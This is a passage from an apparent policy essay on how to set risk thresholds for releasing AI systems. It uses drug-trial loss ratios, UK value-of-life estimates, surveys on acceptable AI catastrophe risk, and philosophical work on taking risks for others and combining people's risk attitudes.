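A simplified trial shows what these percentages imply about the loss ratio L, which here is the cost of approving a useless drug divided by the cost of rejecting a useful one. Suppose the drug is as likely as not to work, and the trial is large enough to pass a useful drug 80 percent of the time at the 2.5 percent threshold. Measured in standard errors, the trial's result then averages 0 for a useless drug and 2.8 for a useful one. The cut-off that minimises the expected loss is

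1.4 + ln(L)/2.8.

| Chance that a useless drug passes | Cut-off, in standard errors | Implied loss ratio L |
|---|---|---|
| 27.9% | 0.59 | 0.1 |
| 8.1% | 1.40 | 1 |
| 2.5% | 1.96 | 4.8 |
| 1.2% | 2.26 | 11 |

In this trial, the usual threshold suits someone who thinks approving a useless drug is about five times as bad as rejecting a useful one. For pancreatic cancer, the calculation implies that rejecting a useful drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one.

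Montazerhodjat and Lo counted patients' losses but didn't ask patients anything. In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) used a choice experiment with heart-failure patients to decide how much weight to give each error. For a hypothetical trial with 600 patients in each group, the best threshold was 3.2 percent, close to the 2.5 percent that regulators already used. It could fall below 2.5 percent for riskier devices or more risk-averse groups of patients.

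The convention has lasted. In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence and can take the consequences of errors into account. But the draft's first approach to trial design is to calibrate these methods to the conventional error rate, as *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog, points out.

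Applied to AI, the drug calculation supports a looser threshold for a system that would probably speed up the search for a pancreatic cancer treatment than for an equally dangerous system that writes advertisements.

### Britain's price for preventing a death

British officials use a single figure, the value of a prevented fatality, to decide whether a safety measure such as a new crash barrier is worth its cost. The figure, now a little over £2 million, represents what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not compensation for a death. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average.

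It is hard to find out what people would pay to reduce a risk. In 1998, Beattie, Covey and colleagues published the first of two papers called *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation*. When they asked people directly, many offered about as much for a small reduction in risk as for a much larger one. Dividing the offer by the reduction in risk therefore gave a higher value of life for small reductions than for large ones.

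In the second paper, Carthy, Chilton and colleagues (1999) avoided tiny probabilities by dividing the question into two parts. They asked 167 people how much they would pay to avoid a certain but temporary injury, and how much compensation would make up for it. They also asked what risk of death people would accept in a treatment for the injury. Suppose that, to avoid the injury, you would pay £5,000 or accept a risk of death of up to 1 in 200. Your answers imply a value of £5,000 × 200, or £1 million, for preventing one death. The researchers' estimates were around £1 million in the prices of the time, and the government based its official value on them.

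Philip Thomas and Geoff Vaughan argued in *Testing the validity of the "value of a prevented fatality" (VPF) used to assess UK safety measures* (2015) that this survey was too small and its method too unsound to support decisions about national safety. The original researchers defended their work in the same journal. Thomas prefers to infer the value from how people trade income against life expectancy, which gives a figure several times higher. A 2020 scoping study for the government covered how to run a new survey, but in the meantime officials have mostly adjusted the old value for inflation and rising incomes.

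The value chosen per death directly affects the loss ratio, L. Suppose releasing an AI system is worth £20 million but could kill 1,000 people. At £2 million per death, the harm is £2 billion, L is 100, and the threshold is about 1 percent. At £8 million per death, L is 400 and the threshold is about 0.25 percent. A system with a 0.5 percent chance of causing those deaths would pass at the lower value and fail at the higher one, so the answers of 167 people surveyed about road injuries could determine whether it is deployed.

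The British calculation also treats 1,000 deaths as exactly 1,000 times as bad as one, although nobody asked the 167 people whether they agreed.

### Australians and airline safety

Surveys have now put questions about acceptable risk from AI to the public. The most detailed one is the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which researchers at the University of Queensland (UQ) ran with 933 Australians. Its technical report dates from November 2025, according to UQ's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The psychologist Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, gives the main results:

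- 94 percent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80 percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Even delays of 50 years had majority support.
- About half would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

Häggström predicted that most people would refuse to accept a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. The Australian result partly supports him, although only about half of the respondents refused, and they were offered a different trade. The result fits less well with Bostrom's arithmetic, in which only life expectancy matters and 20 more years justify a risk of up to 33 percent for someone with 40 years left. Many respondents must have cared about something besides life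 expectancy, or doubted that the benefits would arrive.

The answers about delay support the same conclusion. Most adults alive today would die before a 50-year delay ended, so a majority of the sample would give up almost all chance of benefiting from advanced AI themselves. They may have been thinking of their grandchildren, as Bostrom's critics would expect. Or they may have expected little benefit from it, in which case their answers reflect their opinion of AI more than their attitude to risk.

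A ten-year delay that cuts the risk by 4.5 percentage points reduces it by an average of 0.45 points per year. Someone who supports the delay would therefore accept at most an extra 0.45 points of risk for each year that AI arrives sooner, if they value every year of delay equally.

### Where the factor of 4,000 comes from

Noetel compares the demand for airline safety with forecasts of AI risk. Forecasters with good track records put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent, and AI experts put it at 12 percent. He concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times more dangerous than flying, or 30,000 times if the AI experts are right.

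The comparison depends on average deaths per year. Noetel puts aviation's toll at about 150 deaths a year and likens the risk from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day. With around 300 people on each plane, that is about 550,000 deaths a year, or nearly 4,000 times as many. But a 2 percent risk spread over 75 years is about 1 in 3,750 a year, so a catastrophe would have to kill about 2 billion people to average 550,000 deaths a year. If it killed 10 million, the average would be about 2,700 deaths a year, or 18 times aviation's toll.

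An expected toll of 2 billion is plausible if some of the catastrophes forecasters have in mind would kill everyone. But the respondents asked for airline-level safety without choosing a death toll, a period or an averaging method, and those choices change the comparison by a factor of more than 200.

Airline safety can also mean the risk per flight, which Noetel gives as 1 in 30 million. Passengers usually encounter the risk this way, but an AI release has no obvious equivalent of a flight. The equivalent could be one conversation, one year of use by one person, or the whole release. Engineers would think of the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each catastrophic failure, but very few of the 933 respondents can have had that limit in mind.

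### National security experts and their own limits

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 specialists in the United States between April and July 2026. Most had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The researchers asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI.

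The specialists disagreed widely about the acceptable level of risk. About 35 percent put it below 1 percent, and 26 percent put it at 5 percent or more, including 12 percent who would accept 20 percent or higher. Another 24 percent felt too uncertain to choose.

The survey's most quoted result is that 61 percent thought the risk was at or above their own limit. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes this as a majority of national security experts. But only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer to both questions, so the 61 percent is about 34 people, or three in ten respondents. Of the 56, 45 percent placed the risk in a higher range than their limit, and 16 percent placed both in the same range. This second group could include someone who estimated the risk at 1.5 percent and would accept 4 percent. The share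 of the 56 who thought the risk was too high is therefore between 45 and 61 percent.

The researchers recruited through professional networks and personal recommendations, and they acknowledge that this probably attracted people who already took AI policy seriously. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. That is a reason not to treat the answers as the view of the whole profession, though it doesn't make them wrong.

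The question about limits also mixes people's tolerance for risk with their views on international rivalry, because "AI leadership" means staying ahead of other countries, chiefly China. A specialist who accepts a 20 percent risk might be unusually bold, or might think a Chinese lead would be just as dangerous. In the second case, their tolerance for additional risk could be close to zero.

### From a survey answer to a release threshold

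All these questions are about AI as a whole, but a pass-fail threshold applies to one release at a time. To compare the answers, suppose that a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, that developers release ten leading systems a year for the 24 years to 2050, and that each release gets an equal share of the permitted risk.

| Answer | Group | Limit for one release |
|---|---|---|
| Airline safety, with a release treated like a flight | Australian public | 1 in 30 million |
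| Airline safety, at 150 expected deaths a year | Australian public | 1 in 670,000 |
| The 0.5% risk that remains after a ten-year delay | Australian public | 1 in 48,000 |
| A total risk of 1%, which about half refuse | Australian public | 1 in 24,000 |
| A total risk of 5%, which 26% would accept | US specialists | 1 in 4,700 |
| A total risk of 20%, which 12% would accept | US specialists | 1 in 1,100 |

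A release with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the catastrophe would fail under either interpretation of the airline safety answer and pass under the other two Australian answers. The strictest and loosest limits from that sample differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

Some of the gap comes from the conversion. Someone who supports a delay that leaves a 0.5 percent risk prefers that risk to 5 percent, but may still find it unacceptable. With 50 releases a year instead of ten, the limits per release based on a total risk would be five times stricter, while the 1 in 30 million figure would stay the same.

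The rest comes from the respondents. If all 933 answered both questions, at least 44 percent must have asked for airline safety without refusing the 1 percent risk. They weren't necessarily confused, because the airline question offered nothing in return for more danger, while the 1 percent question offered a stable climate and 20 more years of life. People may also have pictured a chatbot or a medical app when asked about "AI systems", and something far more powerful when asked about catastrophe.

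The answers are more useful for ruling out large risks. Noetel reports that AI researchers and company chief executives estimate the chance of catastrophe at between 2 and 25 percent. Even the lowest estimate is twice the 1 percent risk that half of the Australians surveyed refused to accept in exchange for enormous benefits. A government that let the industry run a 10 percent risk could not plausibly claim that Australians had agreed to it, whichever survey question it cited. These surveys can't settle whether a single release should pass at 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2 million.

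### Wording and the alternative on offer

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much an answer can depend on the alternative offered. In a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 57 percent chose to ban local data centers when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules. The identically worded ban drew 38 percent when the alternative was data centers with guardrails.

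In the same poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. This is good evidence that voters want a pass-fail test, but it doesn't show how convincing the demonstration must be. A developer who is 99 percent sure of keeping control and one who is 99.999 percent sure could both claim to have passed, although the first would be running a risk a thousand times larger.

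Rating scales have the same limitation. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), members of the public rated the severity of the risks of using generative AI to help resolve legal disputes at an average of 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated how acceptable those risks were and explained the trade-offs behind their ratings. Their explanations could help a regulator decide which harms and benefits to include in a later study, but an average severity rating can't be converted into a probability.

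### Patients can say no

The medical studies are a stronger basis for setting thresholds than the AI surveys, mostly for reasons that have little to do with survey technique.

The FDA could rely on the more risk-tolerant patients because the others were free to refuse the implant. If a regulator released a dangerous AI system because a tolerant minority accepted the risk, everyone else would face that risk too.

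Patients also expect to benefit. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an article about the public reaction when AI researchers put the odds of human extinction at 10 percent or more, observes that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That is right about planes and reactors, but people with leukemia have long accepted bone-marrow transplants with a risk of death of 10 percent or more, because the disease would probably kill them otherwise and the transplant might cure them. A healthy person who would gain a slightly better digital assistant, and may not use it, has no comparable reason to accept the risk.

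The same difference weakens the analogy with pancreatic cancer. When regulators set the threshold for a cancer drug, the same group of patients suffers from both kinds of error. A leading AI system could bring profits to its developer, faster research to universities, and a higher risk of a pandemic to people in countries where few can afford the system. The specialists, all based in the United States, weighed benefits to that country against a catastrophe that could kill people anywhere.

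Patients also usually know more about what they are choosing. They live with the disease, and a trial has measured many of the device's risks. The Australians had to imagine a catastrophe that has never happened, and to take the risk figures of 5 percent and 0.5 percent, and the promised benefits, on trust. A respondent who thought the real risk was much higher than 1 percent might refuse a stated risk of 1 percent that they would accept if they believed the figure.

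The people surveyed also don't have to live with the consequences of their answers. They give up nothing by demanding that AI be as safe as airlines, just as Fischhoff's volunteers gave up nothing by calling most technologies too risky. This objection is weaker for questions that include a trade-off, such as the ten-year delay, and regulators should rely on those questions.

Asking people is still worthwhile despite these problems. Someone who can't refuse a risk arguably has a stronger claim to be heard before the decision than a patient who can refuse it afterwards. Without the surveys, officials and executives would have to guess what the public will tolerate, and they could be badly wrong. Citizens' panels could give people more time and information than an online questionnaire, though they can include far fewer people.

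The obesity study suggests a better design than the surveys so far. Participants could choose between pairs of release plans that differ in the number of lives saved, the chance of a catastrophe, its death toll, the length of any delay and who receives the benefits. Each plan would cover a single release over a stated period, so nobody would have to guess how to divide a total risk among releases. Researchers could estimate a maximum acceptable risk for each kind of benefit. They could also include people in countries that would share the danger but receive few of the benefits.

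Researchers should also check whether participants' answers are insensitive to the size of the risk, a problem Beattie and colleagues found with road safety. They could show half the participants catastrophe risks ten times smaller than those shown to the other half, and keep everything else the same. If both halves rejected the same plans, people would be reacting to the word "catastrophe" and not to its probability, and the maximum acceptable risk would come out ten times lower in the half shown the smaller risks.

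## Choosing risks for other people

Even a perfect survey of the public's attitudes to risk wouldn't show that a regulator ought to follow them. Doctors and financial advisers also have to decide whether to follow the attitudes of the person affected when they take risks with someone else's health or money, and philosophers have mostly studied the question through small-scale cases like these.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma sets out the problem in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). A patient who values every year of life equally can have one of two treatments. The first is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The second has a 10 percent chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it, an average loss of 1.8 years. A risk-neutral patient chooses the second treatment. A patient who squares the probability of the better outcome, as in the earlier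 examples of Buchak's theory, finds the second treatment as bad as a certain loss of 3.4 years and refuses it.

Thoma assumes, as a growing number of decision theorists do, that both patients are rational. If they are, the odds and the value of each year don't settle which treatment someone else should choose for them. The person choosing could follow the patient's attitude to risk, choose cautiously if they don't know it, apply one fixed attitude to every patient, or follow their own attitude.

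People don't seem to follow any of these rules consistently. Thoma cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, who found that people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with what they chose for those people. They were more cautious for others than for themselves in some settings and bolder in other settings. Most of them are doing nothing wrong only if decision-makers may use any reasonable attitude to risk they like.

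### Following the person's own attitude

One argument for deference has two premises. The first is that when you choose for someone, you should do what is in their interests. The second is that a person's attitude to risk partly determines which gambles are in their interests. If both are true, the sure loss is better for the cautious patient and the gamble is better for the neutral one, even though the two patients value years of life in the same way.

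Whether the second premise is true depends on what a risk attitude is. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine a cautious saver whose adviser stakes the saver's whole pension on a very risky bet. The bet pays off, leaving the saver slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If the saver dislikes risk in itself, the adviser has still deprived them of something they value, but if their caution was only a strategy for having enough money, they got what they wanted. Buchak sees risk attitudes as strategies, while other decision theorists, such as Stefánsson and Bradley, think people care about the chances themselves.

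Someone who accepts the strategy view can still defend deference by appealing to autonomy. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, compares overriding a person's attitude to risk to paternalism, because both replace the person's judgement about their own welfare with someone else's. He thinks overriding it is even harder to justify if the decision-maker doesn't claim to know better.

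Thoma is less sure. If you always pick the left-hand of two identical lettuces, a friend who shops for you doesn't wrong you by picking the right-hand one. Risk attitudes may matter more to people than that, but a cautious person could still be happy to have a bold adviser.

Deference is hardest to apply when one person's attitudes conflict. A saver might be cautious both about each investment and about being poor in old age. Government bonds suit the first attitude, but over a working life they will very probably leave the saver with less than shares would. An adviser who wants to defer to the saver has to decide which caution to respect. A regulator has a similar problem if the public's attitude changes with the wording of the question, as the experiments on preference reversal suggest it might.

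Thoma also suggests that the duty to defer may be stronger for a stand-in, such as a relative deciding for an unconscious patient, than for an official making a decision that was never the affected person's to make. A regulator who sets a deployment threshold is in the official's position, because no member of the public could have decided alone whether to release an AI system. The case for deference therefore has to rest on people's interests, or on the idea that a state should stay neutral between its citizens' reasonable values.

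### Playing safe when the attitude is unknown

Buchak accepts deference but adds a rule for people whose attitude to risk we don't know. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), she describes an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure the pain of a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You might well choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should give your acquaintance ice, because you don't know that he would take the risk.

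Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. If you choose for someone and they would have done better under a different choice, you owe them a justification, and a stronger one the worse off they are.
2. "You were willing to take that risk" is a good justification, but you can only give it if you know it is true.
3. If you don't know, you need to choose an option that no reasonable person would reject as too risky.
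4. You should therefore assume that the person has the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

People who never drive for fear of an accident can be perfectly consistent, but Buchak thinks they are unreasonable because they give too much weight to the worst case and miss too many good things. Looking only at the worst outcome is unreasonable for the same reason. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), Buchak speculates that a person can reasonably care about the worse half of the possibilities five times as much as the better half, but not much more.

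In the shoulder example, suppose agony has a utility of 0, moderate pain 4, mild pain 5 and relief 10. Heat averages 5 and ice 4.5, so a risk-neutral person uses heat. With five-to-one weights, heat is worth only 1.7 and ice 4.2, so a very cautious person uses ice. But if the weights follow a power curve, like the squaring in the earlier examples, even this person switches to heat once the chance of a spasm passes about 70 percent. A risk-neutral person switches at 45 percent.

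Buchak contrasts this with buying ice cream for a friend whose tastes you don't know. You may pick either flavour, and if you hear that most people like chocolate, that is reason enough to buy it. In her view, though, the fact that most people would take a risk doesn't justify imposing it if you know that a sizeable minority would refuse.

One objection to being cautious on other people's behalf is that someone who missed a wonderful outcome could blame you for avoiding the risk, just as someone who ends up badly could blame you for taking it. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why the two cases differ, but she thinks the asymmetry fits how people behave. If you drive a carpool and find that the seatbelts are broken, you need everyone's permission to drive them anyway, but not to arrive late because you were fixing the seatbelts.

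That example is convincing partly because the safe option gives up so little. Thoma cites a harder case from Hecht, who argues that you may take risks for someone if the gamble might lift them to a minimally decent life. A patient with an incurable disease is in roughly this position if their best hope is a drug that a risky AI system might discover, because playing safe on their behalf would take away that hope.

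Buchak (2026) argued in a July conference lecture that choosing risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people. In earlier work she compared a person's possible future selves to different people with competing claims. On that view, a decision-maker should give priority to the future self who would be worst off. Thoma asks why this priority should disappear once the decision-maker learns that the person is bold. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, disputes a different part of the argument, the assumption that people agreeing on rules for a society should reason as if they were equally likely to be anyone in it.

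Buchak's five-to-one limit is also hard to apply to a deployment gate, because it compares the worse half of the possibilities with the better half, while a catastrophe usually belongs to the worst thousandth. On the power curve, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe counts as about 2.6 in 1,000. At a loss ratio of 100, this lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.38 percent, a fairly modest change. But other curves also give the worse half five times the weight of the better half, and on the most extreme of them the worst thousandth gets about two thirds of the total weight, so hardly any release would pass. Buchak would presumably call that attitude unreasonable, since it resembles that of the person who never drives. But to turn her principle into a threshold, a regulator would need a limit for very small probabilities, which her two papers don't provide.

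### Neutrality for everyone

A regulator could also apply one attitude to risk to everybody, whatever their own. Health economists often do this. They measure how good or bad people find various states of health when nothing is uncertain, convert the answers into quality-adjusted life-years, and recommend the policy with the highest average. In Thoma's example, they would recommend the gamble for both the cautious patient and the neutral one.

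Supporters of risk neutrality start from the premise that every life, or every healthy year, matters equally. They add that over many decisions, someone who maximises the average will almost certainly save more lives than someone who plays safe. Neutrality also keeps an official's temperament out of the decision.

The second premise doesn't help with a decision that comes up only once. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 34 percent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 1.02 lives on average, so neutrality requires it, even though it fails about two times in three. Thoma finds it very hard to see what would be wrong with saving one person for certain, and most people would probably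 agree with her.

### The decision-maker's own attitude

Luc Bovens argues that people deciding for others should have some freedom, and can reasonably choose more cautiously than those others would, because they feel responsible for the result and may have to live with having caused a disaster. Professionals already have this kind of freedom. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a doctor needn't order every test an anxious patient wants or perform every risky operation a bold one requests.

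Thoma replies that if the choice of attitude belongs to the decision-maker, it is unclear why only cautious attitudes should be allowed. A bold doctor could then gamble with a cautious patient's life. The patient might be able to find another doctor, but people exposed to a dangerous AI system usually can't avoid the risk by choosing another developer, and the developer's executives expect to profit from the release. Letting the decision-maker choose the attitude is the weakest of the four positions for a deployment gate, although it is the closest to current practice.

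The positions can also apply to different situations. Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis on regulating therapeutic uses of AI, argues that decision-makers must defer to patients' attitudes to risk whenever they know them. When they don't, they may use their own attitude for a rare decision that affects a few people, but must avoid risk for a rare decision that affects many, and maximise expected utility for a frequent decision.

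Releasing a new frontier model is a rare decision that affects many people, so on Zhou's view it calls for caution. But the model may then give medical advice a million times a day, which makes giving advice a frequent decision. Zhou's rules could therefore require different attitudes to risk for the release and for the advice.

### One gamble or ten thousand

Thoma calls a version of this difficulty the moral proxy problem. An AI agent that isn't morally responsible for its own choices makes them on behalf of some human. It could stand in for its user or the kind of worker it replaces, or for the designer or regulator, who controls how thousands of copies behave.

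Suppose the rescue centre's gamble now has a 50 percent chance of saving three people, so it saves 1.5 people on average. A human coordinator who faces this choice once in a career might reasonably prefer to save one person for certain. With the squared weighting, the gamble is worth 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 lives, which is less than the one life saved by the certain option.

A designer has to choose one rule for every rescue centre that runs the software. If the rule covers 100 rescues with independent results, always taking the safe option saves exactly 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is about 1 in 2,300. The designer can have the same attitude to risk as the coordinator and still reach the opposite decision, because good and bad results largely cancel out over many rescues. The figures in the table are calculated by applying the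 squared weighting to the total number of lives saved, then dividing by the number of rescues.

| Independent rescues under one rule | Value of gambling, in lives per rescue | Value of playing safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.42 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1 |

The designer switches to gambling at only three rescues and is almost risk-neutral at 10,000. Someone who uses the power curve and is at Buchak's limit of reasonable caution would switch at five.

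Thoma's other example is a self-driving car approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 percent chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such incidents, staying in the lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes kills about 200.

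The designer can't reconcile the two viewpoints with a rule that suits everybody, as traffic engineers sometimes can. Each cautious driver still faces the same odds in the same emergency, and gains nothing as a driver from the better average. Copying the drivers' caution will almost certainly lead to more deaths, but ignoring it will leave drivers with cars that make choices they wouldn't have made, and some will have to live with the memory of what happened. Companies and governments will also control decisions that individuals used to make for themselves. Thoma thinks the right answer isn't obvious and may vary with context.

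The designer's viewpoint seems the better starting point for a deployment threshold, since one pass-fail decision covers every copy of the system. The people at risk also have a reason to prefer it. Someone who doesn't know whether they will be the person at the roadside or a passenger in the other car is a third less likely to be killed if cars change lanes. However cautious they are, they have no self-interested reason to prefer the higher chance of death. So a regulator can use a risk-neutral threshold for frequent, independent harms without claiming that cautious users are irrational.

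### When the results don't average out

The results in the rescue table depend on the gambles being independent, but copies of one AI model share the same training and so are unlikely to fail independently. Suppose the software is wrong about a whole type of accident, so that all 100 gambles succeed or fail together. The designer then has an even chance of saving 300 people or nobody. The value per rescue returns to 0.75 and stays there however many rescue centres use the software.

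If the results of any two rescues have a correlation of 0.1, a million rescues spread the risk only about as well as ten independent ones. Gambling is then worth about 1.2 lives per rescue, and adding more rescues never brings that close to 1.5. Kaur's correction for test prompts that share a template uses the same arithmetic. With a correlation of 0.5, the cautious designer goes back to playing safe. A developer who justifies a neutral threshold by its huge number of users therefore needs evidence about how failures are related, as well as how common they are.

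The averaging argument fails more completely when the harm is a single catastrophe. Suppose there are ten leading releases a year for 24 years, as assumed earlier, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The average is 0.24 catastrophes, but there is a 79 percent chance of none and a 21 percent chance of at least one. The total would usually fall within a tenth of its average only after about 100,000 releases, and if the catastrophe were human extinction, there would be no later releases to average over.

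A regulator deciding about catastrophes is therefore in much the same position as the coordinator who faces one rescue, so caution is reasonable here too. A regulator who squares the probability of success would again roughly halve the threshold.

Regulators could reflect this in the gate for a widely used system. They could limit the average number of common, independent failures, such as wrong medical advice caused by unusual details in one patient's case, and take a more cautious attitude to shared flaws and catastrophes. They often won't know before release which failures are independent, but a staged release would limit how many copies could fail together while the developer finds out.

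### Matching the user or setting limits

After an AI passes a gate, there is still the question of how each copy should behave for its own user. Clatterbuck and colleagues wrote three reports on that question for the research group Rethink Priorities, with a grant from OpenAI. The reports cover agentic AI, meaning systems that take complex actions with little supervision.

In one of their examples, Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50 percent chance of getting into the fashionable one without a booking. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would make the same choice for both of them, which would be the wrong choice for Kate.

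The reports compare two models of the relationship between an AI agent and its user. In the proxy model, the agent represents its user, much as a personal assistant does, and should copy the user's attitude to risk. In the off-the-shelf model, the agent is a tool for getting good results, and the developer sets its attitude to risk or keeps it within narrow limits. An agent that sends emails and arranges meetings in Kate's name fits the proxy model well, because other people will treat its choices as hers.

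Under the proxy model, developers must learn each user's attitude to risk, fit a model to it, and use that model to choose actions. They could draw on users' past behaviour, their descriptions of themselves, or their choices between lotteries. Clatterbuck and colleagues trust the first two more than lotteries, which also did poorly in the studies of elicitation methods described earlier. Because even the best available data are rough, they suggest that sorting users into a few ready-made risk classes may work better than training an agent to imitate each person. Banks do something similar when they offer customers cautious, balanced and adventurous portfolios.

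Under the off-the-shelf model, developers need to learn less about each user's attitude to risk, but they have to decide which attitudes are reckless and answer for that decision. A self-driving car shouldn't drive 30 miles per hour over the limit just because its owner would. Developers have duties of care to users and to everyone else, and a reckless agent can expose them to legal claims and damage their reputation. If an agent does something that neither its user nor its developer intended, it may be unclear who is responsible. The reports recommend defining and communicating each party's role in advance.

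Most products will probably combine the two models, with personal settings inside limits set by the developer. A gate should then test the system at the boldest setting users can choose. If 99 percent of users pick the cautious setting, tests at that setting will provide little evidence about the danger from the other 1 percent, and strangers will be exposed to both groups.

### Whether caution would forbid ordinary life

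Most people impose small risks of serious harm on strangers all the time. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, gives the examples of driving, hosting a barbecue and walking a dog of a "dangerous" breed, which people often do for trivial benefits. If we must assume that strangers are very cautious about risk, it seems we should give up these activities.

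Buchak can reply that her principle is about the most cautious *reasonable* attitude, and that she has already called the person who never drives unreasonable. The size of the risk also matters. Burri quotes James Lenman's comparison of a country drive, which imposes a one in a million risk of death on local people, with a hobby of setting off explosions in the kitchen, which imposes a one in ten risk on the neighbours. On the power curve at Buchak's limit, the risk from the drive counts as about 2.6 in a million. Someone who cared 100,000 times as much about avoiding the death as about getting the benefit would still accept the drive, but would refuse the explosions.

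This reply is good enough for activities that benefit the people they endanger. Most people at risk from other drivers also travel by road, so they can accept a general permission to drive as a fair exchange. The reply is less convincing for an AI system that endangers people who get nothing from it. The five-to-one limit describes how one person might weigh their own good and bad prospects, and these people have no good prospects to weigh against the bad ones.

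Caution also applies to the consequences of withholding a system. Buchak criticises the strong precautionary principle, which requires precautions against any serious harm that we can't rule out, because precautions have drawbacks and dangers too. Her own rule compares all the possible outcomes of each option. If a pandemic were spreading and an AI system had a good chance of finding a treatment, the worst outcomes might come from not releasing it, and a very cautious regulator could then favour release.

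Burri doubts that individuals can know the risks they impose. You may know how often dogs in your country injure people, but your own dog, route and habits differ from the average in ways you can't quantify. She concludes that moral principles shouldn't depend on precise figures for each person's risk, and that we should use figures for broader groups with care. Unlike drivers and dog owners, a new kind of AI system may not belong to any such group, so the comparison with driving doesn't show that its risk is small enough to count as ordinary.

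## Combining many risk attitudes into one threshold

Releasing an AI system exposes everyone to its risks, so the release threshold can't adapt to each person's attitude to risk the way an AI assistant can adapt to each user's. A regulator who wants to defer to people with different attitudes has to combine those attitudes into a single limit, and that limit can depend heavily on how they are combined.

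A society might consist of three groups of equal size, with risk-aversion parameters (γ) of 1, 2 and 3. In Jones's first model, with a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, these groups would accept total risks of 33, 4 and 2 percent.

| How the regulator combines the groups | Resulting limit |
|---|---|
| Average the three accepted risks | 13% |
| Average the three loss ratios | 4% |
| Average the three values of γ | 4% |
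| Follow the middle group (the median) | 4% |
| Require every group to agree | 2% |

This is an illustration, not a recommendation, and nobody knows how large the real groups are.

The first two rows use the same information in different units. A limit of 33 percent corresponds to a loss ratio of about 2, a limit of 4 percent to 24, and a limit of 2 percent to 49. Those ratios average 25, which gives a limit just under 4 percent. A regulator who averaged people's probabilities would therefore set a limit more than three times as high as one who averaged the same people's loss ratios.

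Averaging the accepted risks gives the boldest group most of the influence, while averaging γ favours the most cautious group. Suppose the cautious group had a γ of 9 instead of 3. The average accepted risk would stay at about 13 percent, but the average γ would double to 4, and the limit based on it would fall to 1.6 percent. The median limit would stay at 4 percent. Using the median also gives people little reason to exaggerate, whereas someone who wants a limit of 4 percent can lower an average by claiming to want zero. However, the median does not reflect how strongly a minority objects.

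The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving cautious people extra influence. As Mogensen explains, Pettigrew would average the functions that convert probabilities into weights in Buchak's theory, counting more cautious functions more heavily. In the earlier example with a status quo worth 0.9, people who used the probability of success as it is, squared it or cubed it accepted risks of up to 10, 5.1 and 3.5 percent respectively. If these three groups are the same size, an equal average of their functions gives a limit of 5.2 percent. Counting the second group twice and the third group three times lowers it to 4.4 percent. The regulator would still have to decide how much extra weight to give cautious people.

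### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi showed that a few modest-looking assumptions leave only one way to combine people's preferences. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the result with very little mathematics. It has these premises:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. Society also ranks gambles by expected utility.
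3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society. If it is also better for someone, it is better for society. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle.
4. Everyone uses the same probabilities.

If all four hold, society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

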